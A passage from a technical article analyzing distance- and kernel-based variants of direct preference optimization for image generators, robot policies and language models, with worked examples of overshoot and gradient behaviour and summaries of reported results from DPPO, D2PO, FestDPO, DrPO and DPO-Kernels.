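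If a program instead regenerates each image from its own noise, it measures the winner's distance from one output, $m_1$, and the loser's from another, $m_2$. The gap should then include an extra term, $\log C(m_2) - \log C(m_1)$. This term is zero if the distance depends only on the difference between two points and outputs can lie anywhere, because moving $m$ then shifts the unnormalized density without changing its integral. But real outputs are bounded, so $C(m)$ can vary with $m$. For a single action between −1 and 1, with absolute distance and $\alpha = 1$, $C(m)$ is 1.26 at the center of the range and 0.86 at either end. Omitting the extra term can therefore change the gap by 0.38, and the error changes during training as the outputs move.

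The constant also has to be finite. The Cauchy kernel, a similarity of $1/(1+d^2)$, has a finite total on a line but an infinite one in an unbounded space of two or more dimensions. The total can also be infinite when the distance compares only some features of the outputs, since infinitely many outputs may then be at distance zero. Ordinary images always have a finite total because their pixel values have limits. A program can still compute the loss when the total is infinite, but the derivation of DPO doesn't cover such cases, just as it doesn't cover SimPO.

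Even when the constant cancels exactly, the generator doesn't determine how probability falls off around its output. Whoever sets up the training has to choose that falloff, and the choice determines where the output ends up.

### Five distances, five destinations

Take outputs that are single numbers, with the winner at 1 and the loser at −1. The model's output is $m$, and training tries to increase the winner's score minus the loser's. With squared distance this difference is

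$$-(m-1)^2 + (m+1)^2 = 4m$$

which has no maximum. Training moves the output to 1 and then past it, and the loss keeps falling. Other scores behave differently:

| Score | Winner's score minus loser's | Best $m$ | Largest difference | Slope at $m = 0$ | Slope at $m = -5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative squared distance | $4m$ | None | Unlimited | 4 | 4 |
| Negative absolute distance | $\lvert m+1\rvert - \lvert m-1\rvert$ | Every $m \ge 1$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
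| Log of a Cauchy kernel | $\log\frac{1+(m+1)^2}{1+(m-1)^2}$ | 1.41 | 1.76 | 2 | −0.15 |
| Gaussian kernel of width 1 | $e^{-(m-1)^2/2} - e^{-(m+1)^2/2}$ | 1.20 | 0.89 | 1.21 | −0.001 |

Absolute distance stops rewarding movement once the output reaches the winner but doesn't pull the output back if it goes further, whereas the two kernels do. For the Cauchy kernel, setting the slope to zero gives $m^2 = 2$, so the best output is $\sqrt 2$. For the Gaussian kernel, it gives $(m-1)/(m+1) = e^{-2m}$, so the best output is about 1.20. Both peaks lie beyond the winner because the loser still pushes away an output that has reached it.

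Comparing Gaussian kernel values directly gives a different loss from comparing their logs, which are negative squared distances. The loss that compares kernel values has a best output, but the loss that compares their logs does not.

The last column shows a possible drawback of a well-placed peak. The output there is at −5, on the far side of the loser from the winner. Squared distance still pulls it toward the winner at full strength, whereas absolute distance gives no signal. With either kernel the slope is negative, so training moves the output further left, away from both candidates, because the loser is closer and its push outweighs the winner's pull. With the Gaussian kernel the force is so weak that the output would hardly move. The kernel scores work best when the model already produces something close to the winner.

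The table describes a single pair that raters always order the same way. More pairs can stop the overshoot. For example, a second pair with the same winner at 1 and a loser at 3 has a squared-distance difference of $8 - 4m$. This pair pushes $m$ left while the original pushes it right, and the total loss is lowest at $m = 1$. Training with squared distance and no reference policy can therefore reach the winner if the losers surround it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, few datasets have losers on every side.

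Cosine similarity, the fifth score, compares only directions. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Take a winner and a loser of length 1, separated by an angle $\varphi$. For an output of length 1, the difference in scores is $m \cdot (y_w - y_l)$, which is largest when $m$ points along $y_w - y_l$. The cosine of the angle between this direction and the winner is

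$$\frac{y_w \cdot (y_w - y_l)}{\lVert y_w - y_l \rVert} = \frac{1 - \cos\varphi}{2\sin(\varphi/2)} = \sin(\varphi/2)$$

so the best output lies $90° - \varphi/2$ away from the winner.

| Angle between winner and loser | Angle from winner to best output | Difference at the winner | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180° | 0° | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 90° | 45° | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 60° | 60° | 0.50 | 1.00 |
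| 10° | 85° | 0.015 | 0.17 |

Closer pairs cause more overshoot. When the winner and loser are 10° apart, the output that minimizes the loss is almost at right angles to the winner, so the two have very little in common by the loss's measure of similarity. Close pairs also produce smaller gradients, because the gradient is proportional to the length of $y_w - y_l$. A few close pairs among many wide ones may therefore do little harm, but a dataset made by lightly editing each winner consists almost entirely of close pairs.

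### Subtracting the reference removes the winner's position

DPO subtracts the reference policy's score, and it is natural to expect this to keep the output near its starting point. Write $m_0$ for the reference model's output. With squared distances, the preference gap is

$$-\lVert y_w - m \rVert^2 + \lVert y_l - m \rVert^2 + \lVert y_w - m_0 \rVert^2 - \lVert y_l - m_0 \rVert^2$$

Every squared term cancels, much as in the Gaussian robot policy's implicit reward, and only the cross terms remain:

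$$2\,(y_w - y_l) \cdot (m - m_0)$$

The gap increases at a constant rate as the output moves in the direction from loser to winner, and it doesn't change when the output moves perpendicular to that direction. Nothing in the formula pulls the output back toward $m_0$. Whatever distance is used, the reference's two terms are constants, so they affect how fast the output moves but not which output gives the largest gap.

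More strangely, the winner's absolute position no longer matters. Moving the winner and the loser by the same amount leaves $y_w - y_l$ unchanged, so a pair at 1 and −1 trains the model exactly as a pair at 101 and 99 does.

The example with two losers shows how a reference can keep a model from moving toward the winner. The winner is at 1 and the losers are at −1 and 3. Without a reference, the loss is lowest at $m = 1$. With a reference, the two gaps become $4(m - m_0)$ and $-4(m - m_0)$. They always sum to zero, so the loss is lowest when both are zero, at $m = m_0$. A model that starts at −5 therefore stays there, even though the output at 1 won both comparisons.

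Absolute distance and the two kernels don't have this problem, because their slopes depend on $m$. With squared distance, a developer can drop the reference, or build pairs whose loser is close to the model's current output, so that the direction from loser to winner is roughly the same as the direction from the output to the winner.

### DPPO: a smaller weight for the loser

The idea of comparing distances is slightly older than DPO. In *Designing an Offline Reinforcement Learning Objective from Scratch* (January 2023), An, Lee and colleagues trained policies on pairs of recorded trajectories by moving the policy closer to the trajectory that had earned more reward. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (October 2023), they replaced the rewards with human judgments and named the method DPPO. They cite DPO as concurrent work.

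A rater compares two segments of robot behavior, each 100 steps long. DPPO measures how far the policy's actions are from the recorded ones, using the expected Euclidean distance (the ordinary one, without squaring) and averaging over the steps:

$$D(\pi, \text{segment}) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)} \lVert a - a_t \rVert$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps. The loss has the same logistic form as DPO, with negative distances as scores and no reference policy. An and colleagues noticed a weakness in it. If the winner's distance is 1 and the loser's is 2, the gap is 1. If the policy drifts until the distances are 11 and 12, the gap is still 1, so the loss doesn't penalize a policy for leaving the preferred behavior far behind. Their remedy is to multiply the loser's distance by a weight $\lambda$ below 1:

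$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\lambda D_l - D_w\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the difference is 0 for distances of 1 and 2 but −5 for distances of 11 and 12.

The remedy suits Euclidean distance especially well. Suppose that the winning and losing actions answer the same state. By the triangle inequality, the loser's distance from the output is at most the winner's distance plus the separation between the two, so

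$$\lambda \lVert y_l - m \rVert - \lVert y_w - m \rVert \;\le\; \lambda \lVert y_w - y_l \rVert - (1 - \lambda) \lVert y_w - m \rVert$$

The right-hand side is largest when $m = y_w$, where the two sides are equal. For any $\lambda$ below 1, the best output is therefore exactly the winner, in any number of dimensions. Squared distance still overshoots with a weight, because its best output is

$$m = y_w + \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(y_w - y_l)$$

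In the one-dimensional example, the action is 3 when $\lambda = 0.5$ and 1.22 when $\lambda = 0.1$. For a single pair in the same state, the usual contrastive preference learning weight of 0.5 would move the action past the winner by the full distance between winner and loser.

In DPPO, though, the two segments come from different trajectories and pass through different states. The triangle inequality therefore doesn't prevent a policy that could imitate the winner in the winner's states and move arbitrarily far from the loser's actions in the loser's states. Other pairs help limit this, since most segments win some comparisons and lose others. If all pairs have about the same gradient weight, the policy moves toward the actions in a segment that wins a fraction $p$ of its comparisons when $p > \lambda(1-p)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the segment must win more than a third of its comparisons.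 With $\lambda = 0.1$, more than one in eleven is enough, so the policy imitates nearly everything except the worst segments.

An and colleagues used 0.5 for simulated walking and running, and 0.1 for a robot hand turning a pen and a robot arm in a kitchen. They had 100 to 500 human labels per task, some of which they made themselves. They trained a separate network on these labels to predict preferences, then used it to label pairs from a much larger set of recordings. This network therefore labeled most of the comparisons that trained the policy.

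The scores below are averages over each group of tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The comparison method learned a reward from the same kind of labels and then ran reinforcement learning. The last column shows the scores from running the same reinforcement learning algorithm on the true rewards.

| Tasks | DPPO | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
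| Walking and running | 78.8 | 67.8 | 82.7 |
| Pen turning | 75.7 | 48.0 | 52.6 |
| Kitchen | 51.0 | 44.1 | 54.7 |

On the pen tasks, DPPO beat even a method that had the true rewards. An and colleagues suspect that the hand's 24 action dimensions are difficult for methods that estimate the value of each action. The small $\lambda$ makes plain imitation a useful comparison. Imitating only the best 10% of trajectories, as ranked by a learned reward, did worse than DPPO on the pen tasks, with a score of 28.4, but its score of 47.2 on the kitchen tasks was close to DPPO's.

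In tests on one hopping dataset, the weight mattered for performance, but its exact value mattered less. An and colleagues used deterministic policies in these experiments because they found no benefit from random ones, so the expected distance was the distance from one predicted action.

### D2PO: pairs that follow the model

Kim and colleagues use the energy surrogate in D2PO to make image generation faster. A diffusion model needs many denoising steps to produce a good image. D2PO keeps the network frozen and trains only the sampler's settings, which are the noise level and how strongly to follow the prompt at each of, say, four steps.

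Software makes both images in each pair, without human raters. The loser is a degraded copy of the fast sampler's output, for example a blurred one. The winner comes from the same sampler, starting from the same noise but taking twice as many steps. The program measures the distance to both images from a single output, so the constant cancels.

To compute the distance between two images, D2PO adds the same noise to both, uses the frozen network to predict the noise in each, and takes the squared difference between the predictions. It averages over noise levels because large amounts of noise bring out differences in layout and small amounts bring out differences in texture. Diffusion-DPO instead compares each prediction with the true noise.

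This is a squared distance with a reference, so the linear formula applies. Write $g$ for the network's noise prediction. At each noise level the gap is

$$2\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big) \cdot \big(g(m) - g(m_0)\big)$$

The loss alone doesn't determine where the winner is, but the way D2PO builds its pairs makes up for much of this. At every step, the program makes new pairs with a copy of the current output as the loser, so the direction from loser to winner keeps pointing roughly toward the better image. The sampler also has only a few adjustable numbers, which limits how far it can overshoot.

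Some overshoot may remain even if the fast sampler already matches the slow one. The winner and the output are then the same image, but the loser is still a blurred copy of it, so adding more fine detail to the output still widens the gap.

The results fit that reading but don't establish it. The comparison below uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and includes LD3, an earlier method that trains the fast sampler to reproduce a slower sampler's images. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, and lower is better. HPS is the score from a model trained to predict which images people choose, and higher is better.

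| Steps | Method | FID | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | LD3 | 17.60 | 0.2191 |
| 4 | D2PO | 15.69 | 0.2237 |
| 7 | LD3 | 12.41 | 0.2434 |
| 7 | D2PO | 12.71 | 0.2513 |

With four steps, D2PO is better on both measures. With seven steps, it has the higher preference score, but its images are slightly further from real ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the usual trade-off between quality and diversity. A steady push toward sharper detail could produce the same pattern, and nobody has tested which explanation is right.

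Of the parts they varied, the choice of distance had the largest effect. Replacing the noise-prediction distance with LPIPS, a standard measure of perceptual similarity, raised the four-step FID from 15.69 to 17.88. Replacing the moving winner with a fixed one raised it only to 16.91.

In a blind study with 30 prompts and seven steps, people gave D2PO 60.3% of their votes, LD3 27.6% and a third method 12.1%. Some of that lead may come from D2PO's larger training budget. With 16 times its usual data and training time, LD3 reached an HPS of 0.2502 at seven steps, almost equal to D2PO's 0.2513.

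### When the policy's variance shrinks

There can be a reason to use distances even when a robot policy has a usable likelihood, as it does when it predicts a Gaussian. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a robot arm while a person watches and takes over when it goes wrong. Each takeover gives a preference pair for one state without extra labeling, with the person's action as the winner and the policy's own action as the loser.

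Their policy draws a number $u$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, then squashes it into the range from −1 to 1 to get the action. Write $u_w$ and $u_l$ for the values of $u$ that give the winning and losing actions. For one component of the action, the difference in log-probabilities is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{(u_w - u_l)(2\mu - u_w - u_l)}{2v}$$

Its slope in $\mu$ is $(u_w - u_l)/v$. When $\mu$ is halfway between the two actions, the logistic function gives the pair a weight of one half, so the size of the gradient is

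$$\frac{\lvert u_w - u_l \rvert}{2v}$$

Policies usually become less random as they learn. For two actions one unit apart, the gradient is 2 when the variance is 0.25, 50 when it is 0.01 and 5,000 when it is 0.0001, and it has no upper limit. (The proof leaves out a constant that the squashing adds to the difference. Including it would change the weight of one half to some other fixed number, so the gradient would still grow without limit.)

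The behavior near the halfway point is no better. With a variance of 0.01, moving $\mu$ by 0.1 from that point toward the winner raises the difference in log-probabilities to 10, which cuts the pair's weight to 0.00005 and the gradient to only 0.005. Moving $\mu$ by 0.1 toward the loser instead gives a gradient of 100. The smooth logistic loss then acts something like a switch, because a small change in the policy can take a pair from almost no influence to a very large gradient.

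Liu and colleagues avoid this by leaving the variance out. They apply the preference to the mean action $m$, the squashed value of $\mu$, with the loss

$$\lVert m - y_w \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\lVert m - y_l \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

One term pulls the mean action toward the person's action, and the other pushes it away from the policy's earlier action. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The paper proves that the gradient for each component of $\mu$ is at most $4 + 4/\epsilon^2$, whatever the variance. This limit can still be high. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ it is about 40,000, although in one dimension the push away from the earlier action peaks at around 650.

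The loss can also overshoot in its own way. The strength of its push away from the loser depends on the absolute distance to the loser and isn't scaled by the distance between the winner and loser. In one dimension, with a winner at 0.1, a loser at −0.1 and a very small $\epsilon$, the loss is lowest at about 0.95, near the end of the action range. With this term alone, a person's slight correction would teach the robot a drastic one. In practice, the term has a weight of 0.2 and is combined with ordinary reinforcement learning, which can keep the action from moving that far.

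A simpler option is to keep the logistic loss but hold the variance in the score constant. The score is then a squared distance, and its gradient on the mean action can't exceed $2\beta$ times the distance between winner and loser. Squared distance can still cause overshoot, but the gradient no longer grows without bound as the policy's variance shrinks.

Compared with an earlier system, the full method, PACT, raised average success on five real-robot tasks from 58.0% to 82.5% and reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%. Most of the gain probably comes from another part of the method, which lowers the estimated value of the actions that led to each takeover. On a block insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with both parts, 80% without the preference loss and 60% without the corrected values. The experiments don't include a version with a log-probability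 loss, so they can't show how often the exploding gradient causes problems in practice.

### Measuring from many outputs

The energy surrogate is centered on one output, but a generator produces a different output for each starting noise. If raters preferred one picture of a dog, a loss that measures each output's distance from that picture pulls every output toward it. D2PO avoids this because its winner starts from the same noise as the output, but datasets of human choices usually don't contain winners matched in this way.

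*FestDPO* draws several outputs for the prompt and averages a Gaussian kernel over them to estimate the likelihood:

$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_h(y, m_i)$$

Here $m_1, \dots, m_N$ are the generated outputs and $h$ is the kernel's width. The program computes the same estimate for the reference model, with the same noises, and puts both estimates into the ordinary DPO loss. When $N = 1$, the log of the estimate is a negative squared distance plus a constant, so the method reduces to the energy surrogate with squared distance.

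Averaging similarities can rank generators differently from averaging distances. Suppose a generator matches the winner half the time and misses by 8 otherwise. Its average distance from the winner is 4, worse than that of a generator that always misses by 3. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the average similarity is 0.50 for the first generator and 0.01 for the second. Like a likelihood, the kernel average rewards a generator for producing the winner some of the time, and its gradient acts mostly on outputs already near the winner.

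*FestDPO* proves that its loss converges to the true DPO loss as $N$ grows, provided that $h$ shrinks slowly enough for $N h^D$ to keep growing, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. With 10 dimensions and a width of 0.5, $h^D$ is about 1/1,000, so even a rough estimate would take many thousands of outputs. The image experiments used 12 outputs, and going from 8 to 24 hardly changed the results (PickScore, another model of human choices, rose from 23.06 to 23.14). This suggests that the method works with few samples, but not that 12 are enough to approximate the likelihood. In a one-dimensional test where the correct answer could be computed, four kinds of generator all came within a KL divergence of about 0.003 of it.

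Using more outputs doesn't fix the overshoot that occurs with squared distance. If all $N$ outputs move together past the winner and away from the loser, the estimated gap keeps growing while the winner's estimated probability falls. With an exact likelihood, the gap can also grow while the winner's probability falls, which is called likelihood displacement.

People rated images that SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, produced for 80 prompts before and after training. The average rating for matching the prompt rose from 3.68 to 4.20 with FestDPO, compared with 3.77 with PSO and 3.70 with DrPO, two other preference methods for fast generators. The average rating for visual appeal rose from 3.15 to 3.86 with FestDPO, compared with 3.29 with PSO and 3.16 with DrPO. FestDPO also measures its distances in the feature space of a trained image encoder, so its ratings reflect the choice of features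 as well as the averaging over outputs.

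## Choosing the feature space and the kernel

The distance between two images depends on which numbers represent them. Suppose a picture consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, with black as 0 and white as 1. Shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by 1, although a viewer would hardly notice. Replacing them with flat gray changes every pixel by only 0.5, so the gray image is four times closer to the original in squared pixel distance than the shifted stripes are. If the original were the winner, training on pixel distance would favor gray over slightly shifted stripes.

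The usual remedy is to pass both outputs through a feature extractor $\phi$, typically a network trained for some other task, and measure the distance between their features. The extractor stays frozen, but the gradient passes through it to the generator. Two images with the same features get the same loss, so training can only improve properties that the features capture.

Kernels also have trouble with raw data, which *A Long-Short Flow-Map Perspective for Drifting Models* (2026) attributes to the curse of dimensionality, where distances become uninformative because points have very many coordinates. Stable Diffusion's latents, the compressed images that its network works on, have 16,384 numbers each. If these were independent standard Gaussian values, the squared distance between two latents would average 32,768 and typically vary by only about 1%. A Gaussian kernel as wide as the typical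 distance would then give every image almost the same similarity. With a kernel one-twentieth as wide, a 1% smaller squared distance would multiply the similarity by about seven, so one or two images would dominate. Real latents have more structure, but a useful width can still be hard to find.

Features help only if the kernel weights are computed from them too. According to the same paper, a method can measure movement in feature space but still compute these weights from the original data, and then the problem remains.

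### A sum of kernels as the odds of winning

*Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) introduces DrPO, a method for training image generators that need only one step. DrPO compares an output with many winners and many losers, whereas the losses in the previous section use one of each. For each prompt, the generator makes 24 images and a reward model scores them. DrPO then draws 12 pairs from these images and labels the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner.

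Write $z$ for the features of one output. Let $S^+(z)$ be the sum of its kernel similarities to all the winners, and $S^-(z)$ the sum of its similarities to all the losers. DrPO's score is

$$E(z) = \gamma \log \frac{S^+(z)}{S^-(z)}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. $S^+$ is large when many winners lie near $z$, and $S^-$ when many losers do. With $\gamma = 1$, the score is therefore an estimate of the log odds that an image like this one wins against a random opponent. If there are nine winners for every loser nearby, the odds are 9 to 1 and the score is about 2.2.

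These odds depend on an image's rank, not on the size of its reward. An image that outranks 90% of the others wins 90% of its random comparisons, whether its reward is slightly higher than theirs or much higher.

With one winner at $a^+$, one loser at $a^-$ and a Gaussian kernel of width $h$, the formula reduces to a difference of squared distances:

$$E(z) = \frac{\gamma}{2h^2}\big(\lVert z - a^- \rVert^2 - \lVert z - a^+ \rVert^2\big)$$

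Its behavior changes with more images. Suppose each image's feature is a single number, with winners at 1 and 6, losers at −1 and 4, and $h = \gamma = 1$. The table compares the kernel sums with the average of two single-pair scores, which pair the winner at 1 with the loser at −1 and the winner at 6 with the loser at 4.

| Output | Score from kernel sums | Average of single-pair scores |
|---|---|---|
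| −1 (a loser) | −2.0 | −7 |
| 1 (a winner) | 1.9 | −3 |
| 4 (a loser) | −1.9 | 3 |
| 6 (a winner) | 2.0 | 7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 15 |

The kernel sums give both winners a high score and both losers a low one. The single-pair scores only increase to the right, so they rank the loser at 4 above the winner at 1. Putting each pair through DPO's logistic loss doesn't correct this ranking, since the total loss is lower at 4 (2.1) than at 1 (8.1).

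The last row shows that the kernel estimate fails far from every image in the batch. At 10, the score is also 10, which corresponds to odds of 22,000 to 1. There, the nearest winner and loser dominate the sums, and the score overshoots just as squared distance does. DrPO reduces this risk by drawing new images from the current generator at every step, which keeps the winners and losers close to the outputs it is training.

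With a Gaussian kernel, the gradient of the score is

$$\nabla_z E = \frac{\gamma}{h^2}\big(\mu^+(z) - \mu^-(z)\big)$$

Here $\mu^+(z)$ and $\mu^-(z)$ are averages of the winners and losers in which nearby images count most. Each output therefore moves in the direction from the local losers to the local winners. DrPO adds a similar term that pulls outputs toward images from the frozen base model. It then sets a target a short way along the combined direction and trains the generator to reach it. DrPO doesn't use a logistic function, so easy comparisons don't lose influence as they do in DPO.

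### Features matter more than the kernel

Jiang and colleagues varied the components of DrPO on SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion. PickScore, a model of human choices, ranked the images during training and was also the main test metric, so a higher PickScore mostly means training optimized its target well. The aesthetic score comes from a separate model that rates an image's appeal without using the prompt.

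| Part varied | Setting | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No preference training | 21.88 | 6.054 |
| Kernel | Cosine | 23.63 | 6.509 |
| Kernel | Gaussian (RBF) | 23.50 | 6.590 |
| Kernel | Exponential | 23.53 | 6.594 |
| Kernel | Laplacian | 23.51 | 6.515 |
| Features | Latent-MAE, default layers | 23.55 | 6.513 |
| Features | Latent-MAE, final layer only | 23.48 | 6.506 |
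| Features | DINOv2 | 22.28 | 6.252 |
| Features | Raw latents | 20.52 | 4.543 |
| Images per prompt | 16 | 23.24 | 6.409 |
| Images per prompt | 32 | 23.57 | 6.599 |

Latent-MAE is a network trained to fill in hidden parts of latents, and DINOv2 is a general-purpose image encoder. The four kernels differ by only 0.13 in PickScore. The paper reports scores from 23.49 to 23.55 for what appear to be the same default settings, so the Gaussian, exponential and Laplacian kernels are practically tied. The cosine kernel scores slightly higher, but Jiang and colleagues consider only the Gaussian theoretically sound, because it is the only one for which the update follows the gradient of the estimated log odds.

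DrPO's other steps probably make the choice of kernel matter less. The program divides distances by their average in the batch, computes the update for several kernel widths, rescales each result to a standard size and adds them up. These steps may remove much of the difference between a steep kernel and a gentle one.

*Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) introduced this kind of update for matching generated images to real ones, and also found it fairly insensitive to kernel details. Normalizing the similarities only across the images that attract or repel an output gave an FID of 8.92. Normalizing across the outputs as well improved the FID to 8.46, and training still worked without any normalization.

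Changing the features has a much larger effect. With raw latents, both scores fell below those of the untrained model, and the aesthetic score dropped by a quarter. One possible reason is that the distances between raw latents are all similar, which turns the local averages into averages over the whole batch. Every output would then get the same push toward a blend of unrelated images.

The best feature extractor for one generator may not be the best for another. Jiang and colleagues compared three kinds of features on SDXL-Turbo, a larger one-step model, after 100 training steps. DINOv2, which had done poorly on SD-Turbo, raised PickScore by 0.420, nearly as much as the 0.475 from an MAE encoder for ordinary images. The internal activations of the frozen base generator gave the largest gain, 0.662, and need no extra encoder.

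The features also limit what the model can learn from a reward. Jiang and colleagues warn that the update may be only weakly related to the preference if the features do not capture the relevant property, such as the number of objects or the layout. They also trained SD-Turbo using an automatic checker that ranked images by whether they followed instructions about these properties. Accuracy rose from 33.8% to 42.5% on counting and from 8.0% to 13.0% on the positions of objects. The features must therefore carry some information about both, but the trained model still got most of these prompts wrong. A better feature space might help, but the generator may also produce too few correct images to reward.

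### Comparing DrPO with one-step DPO

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues adapted DPO to the same generators. Their score is the negative squared distance between either raw latents or latent-MAE features. The loss also subtracts the reference model's score, so the winner's own position cancels in either representation. In their experiments, they set $\beta$ to 30 and added no further penalty for moving away from the reference.

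| Method | Images in training | SD-Turbo PickScore | SDXL-Turbo PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 21.88 | 22.45 |
| One-step DPO | Recorded pairs | 22.02 | 22.77 |
| One-step GRPO | The model's own | 21.98 | 22.50 |
| DrPO | The model's own | 23.49 | 23.66 |

DrPO and DPO were trained on different data, so the table doesn't show how much of DrPO's clear lead comes from the kernel sums and how much comes from the data. DPO used recorded pairs of images, while DrPO used fresh images from the generator, ranked by the same PickScore model used to score the final results.

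Fresh data alone doesn't guarantee a large gain. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares rewards within a group of outputs, also scored the model's own images but improved SD-Turbo by only 0.10. However, this version worked in raw latents, so the small gain could be due to the representation as much as to the algorithm.

In a fairer test, DrPO and one-step DPO both used recorded pairs. DrPO still did better than both versions of one-step DPO, but all the scores stayed within a few tenths of a point of the base model's, whereas DrPO with fresh images gained 1.6 points. Most of DrPO's advantage in the main comparison therefore seems to depend on fresh, ranked images.

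Even this test says little about kernel sums if a prompt has only one recorded pair, as is common in preference datasets. In that case DrPO's preference update has the form

$$A^+ A^-\,(a^+ - a^-)$$

where $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the normalized similarities of the output to the winner and the loser. This is the same direction in feature space as with squared distance. Any remaining advantage over DPO in the same features would have to come from the size of the steps, the pull toward the base model or another part of the procedure. Jiang and colleagues suggest pooling pairs from similar prompts, which would give the kernels more neighbors to work with.

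### DPO-Kernels

Das, Trivedy and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantically-Aware, Kernel-Enhanced, and Divergence-Rich Paradigm for Direct Preference Optimization*, use kernels for a different purpose. Their method, DPO-Kernels, trains language models and keeps the exact log-probabilities. It starts from a hybrid objective:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} + \gamma \log \frac{e_w}{e_l}$$

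Here $e_w$ and $e_l$ measure how similar the winner and the loser are to the prompt, according to their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the texts), and $\gamma$ weights this comparison. A separate penalty keeps the policy near the reference. Das and colleagues then apply a polynomial, Gaussian, spectral or Mahalanobis kernel, or a learned mixture of all four.

A kernel normally takes two points and gives their similarity. In DPO-Kernels it takes a single number, the log of a ratio, so it changes the shape of the loss and doesn't replace the likelihood. Write $u$ for the log-probability ratio. The Gaussian version of the probability term is

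$$e^{-u^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

and the objective maximizes it. But this term is largest at $u = 0$, when the winner and loser are equally probable. With $\sigma = 1$, it falls from 1 at $u = 0$ to 0.14 at $u = 2$, so training would undo a correct preference. Minimizing it wouldn't work either, because a pair in the wrong order would move further in the wrong direction.

The polynomial version, $(u + c)^d$, has a similar problem when $d$ is even, but not when it is odd. With $d = 2$ and $c = 1$, a pair at $u = -3$ scores 4 and a pair at $u = -4$ scores 9, so training would make an already overrated loser even more probable.

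Das and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 with data from 12 preference datasets and tested it on factuality, reasoning, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. They report that the hybrid loss beat standard DPO even without a kernel, that the Gaussian was the best single kernel and that the mixture did best overall. The mixture needed three to four times as much computation as DPO. Since the published Gaussian formula works against the preferences, the experiments probably used something different, so we can't treat the scores as evidence for the formula.

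### What fixed embeddings can change

The embedding term can directly shape what the policy learns only if it changes when the policy changes. In the experiments, the embeddings came from jina-embeddings-v3, an existing text encoder separate from Llama. The prompt, winner and loser are recorded texts, so $e_w$ and $e_l$ don't depend on Llama's parameters.

The paper is inconsistent about this. Its gradient calculation assumes that the embeddings are differentiable in the parameters being trained, and a comparison with RLHF describes them as adapting while the policy trains. Neither can be true if the encoder is external and frozen. Training the encoder as well would give it a gradient, but the policy would still receive none.

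When the embeddings are fixed, the effect of the embedding term depends on where it appears in the objective. In their detailed formulas, Das and colleagues apply the kernel separately to the probability ratio and the embedding ratio and add the results, so the embedding term is a constant and doesn't affect training. The term is also constant in the plain hybrid objective, so that objective's reported advantage over DPO must have another cause, such as a difference between the formula and the code.

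If both ratios go into the same nonlinear function, the embedding term becomes an offset for each pair, much like a target margin. This offset can change how strongly a pair affects training, but not the direction in which the pair pushes the policy's log-probabilities, unless the function's slope changes sign.

Under DPO's logistic loss, a pair whose scaled preference gap is 0.3 has a gradient weight of 0.43. If the embedding similarities are 0.8 for the winner and 0.6 for the loser, with $\gamma = 1$, the offset is $\log(0.8/0.6) = 0.29$, which lowers the weight to 0.36. If the similarities are swapped, the weight rises to 0.50 instead. The loss would therefore emphasize pairs in which the winner chosen by raters has the lower similarity. Das and colleagues want the embeddings to do the opposite and limit training on winners that lack semantic support.

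DrPO also uses a frozen encoder, but applies it to an image the model has just generated. The image depends on the model's parameters, so the gradient can pass through the encoder. This is harder with text because generating it involves choosing discrete tokens, which blocks an ordinary gradient.

In *DETONATE*, Das extends DPO-Kernels to image generators, again with a hybrid loss, using Gaussian, polynomial and wavelet kernels. The accompanying dataset has 100,000 pairs designed to expose harmful or biased images involving race, gender and disability, and the kernel method outperformed standard DPO on these cases. An embedding term can guide an image model directly if it embeds the model's own denoised image, but not if it embeds a recorded winner, because that embedding is a constant.

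Fixed embeddings can still be useful as explicit weights. *Sem-DPO* (Mohamed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to rewrite prompts for image generators. Its loss uses embeddings to give a pair less weight when the winning rewrite is far in meaning from the original prompt, but not to decide which rewrite is better. Across three benchmarks, this raised the similarity between images and text by 8–12% and scores from models of human preference by 5–9%, compared with DPO.

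### Checking a distance before training

A distance is suitable for preference training if raters prefer the outputs that score better under it. A researcher can check this without training anything. For each of a few hundred prompts, the researcher generates several outputs from the starting model and scores each one as the loss would, from its distances to the recorded winner and loser. Raters then compare the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs, shown in random order.

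With 400 prompts, chance moves the result by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. If raters choose the higher-scoring output 60% of the time, the score is clearly informative, while 52% could easily be luck. The test covers only outputs that the starting model can produce, so a good result doesn't rule out overshoot later in training.

For kernel sums, raters' existing judgments may be enough to choose the features and kernel if there are many per prompt. The test is to leave out one pair, use the rest to estimate the odds for each of its outputs, and check whether the preferred output gets the higher estimate. The same pairs can serve to test any feature extractor, kernel or width. Near-duplicates are best left out as a group, because a remaining copy of the preferred output would make any distance look good.

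Testing individual properties also helps. If raters care about the number of cups in a picture, one can compare the feature distance between two images that differ only in this number with the distance between two that differ only in lighting. If the change in lighting moves the features ten times as far, a missing cup will hardly affect a loss based on feature distance.

Das and colleagues propose a measure that needs no new ratings. For distances $d$ from the prompt $x$, it is the average over all pairs of

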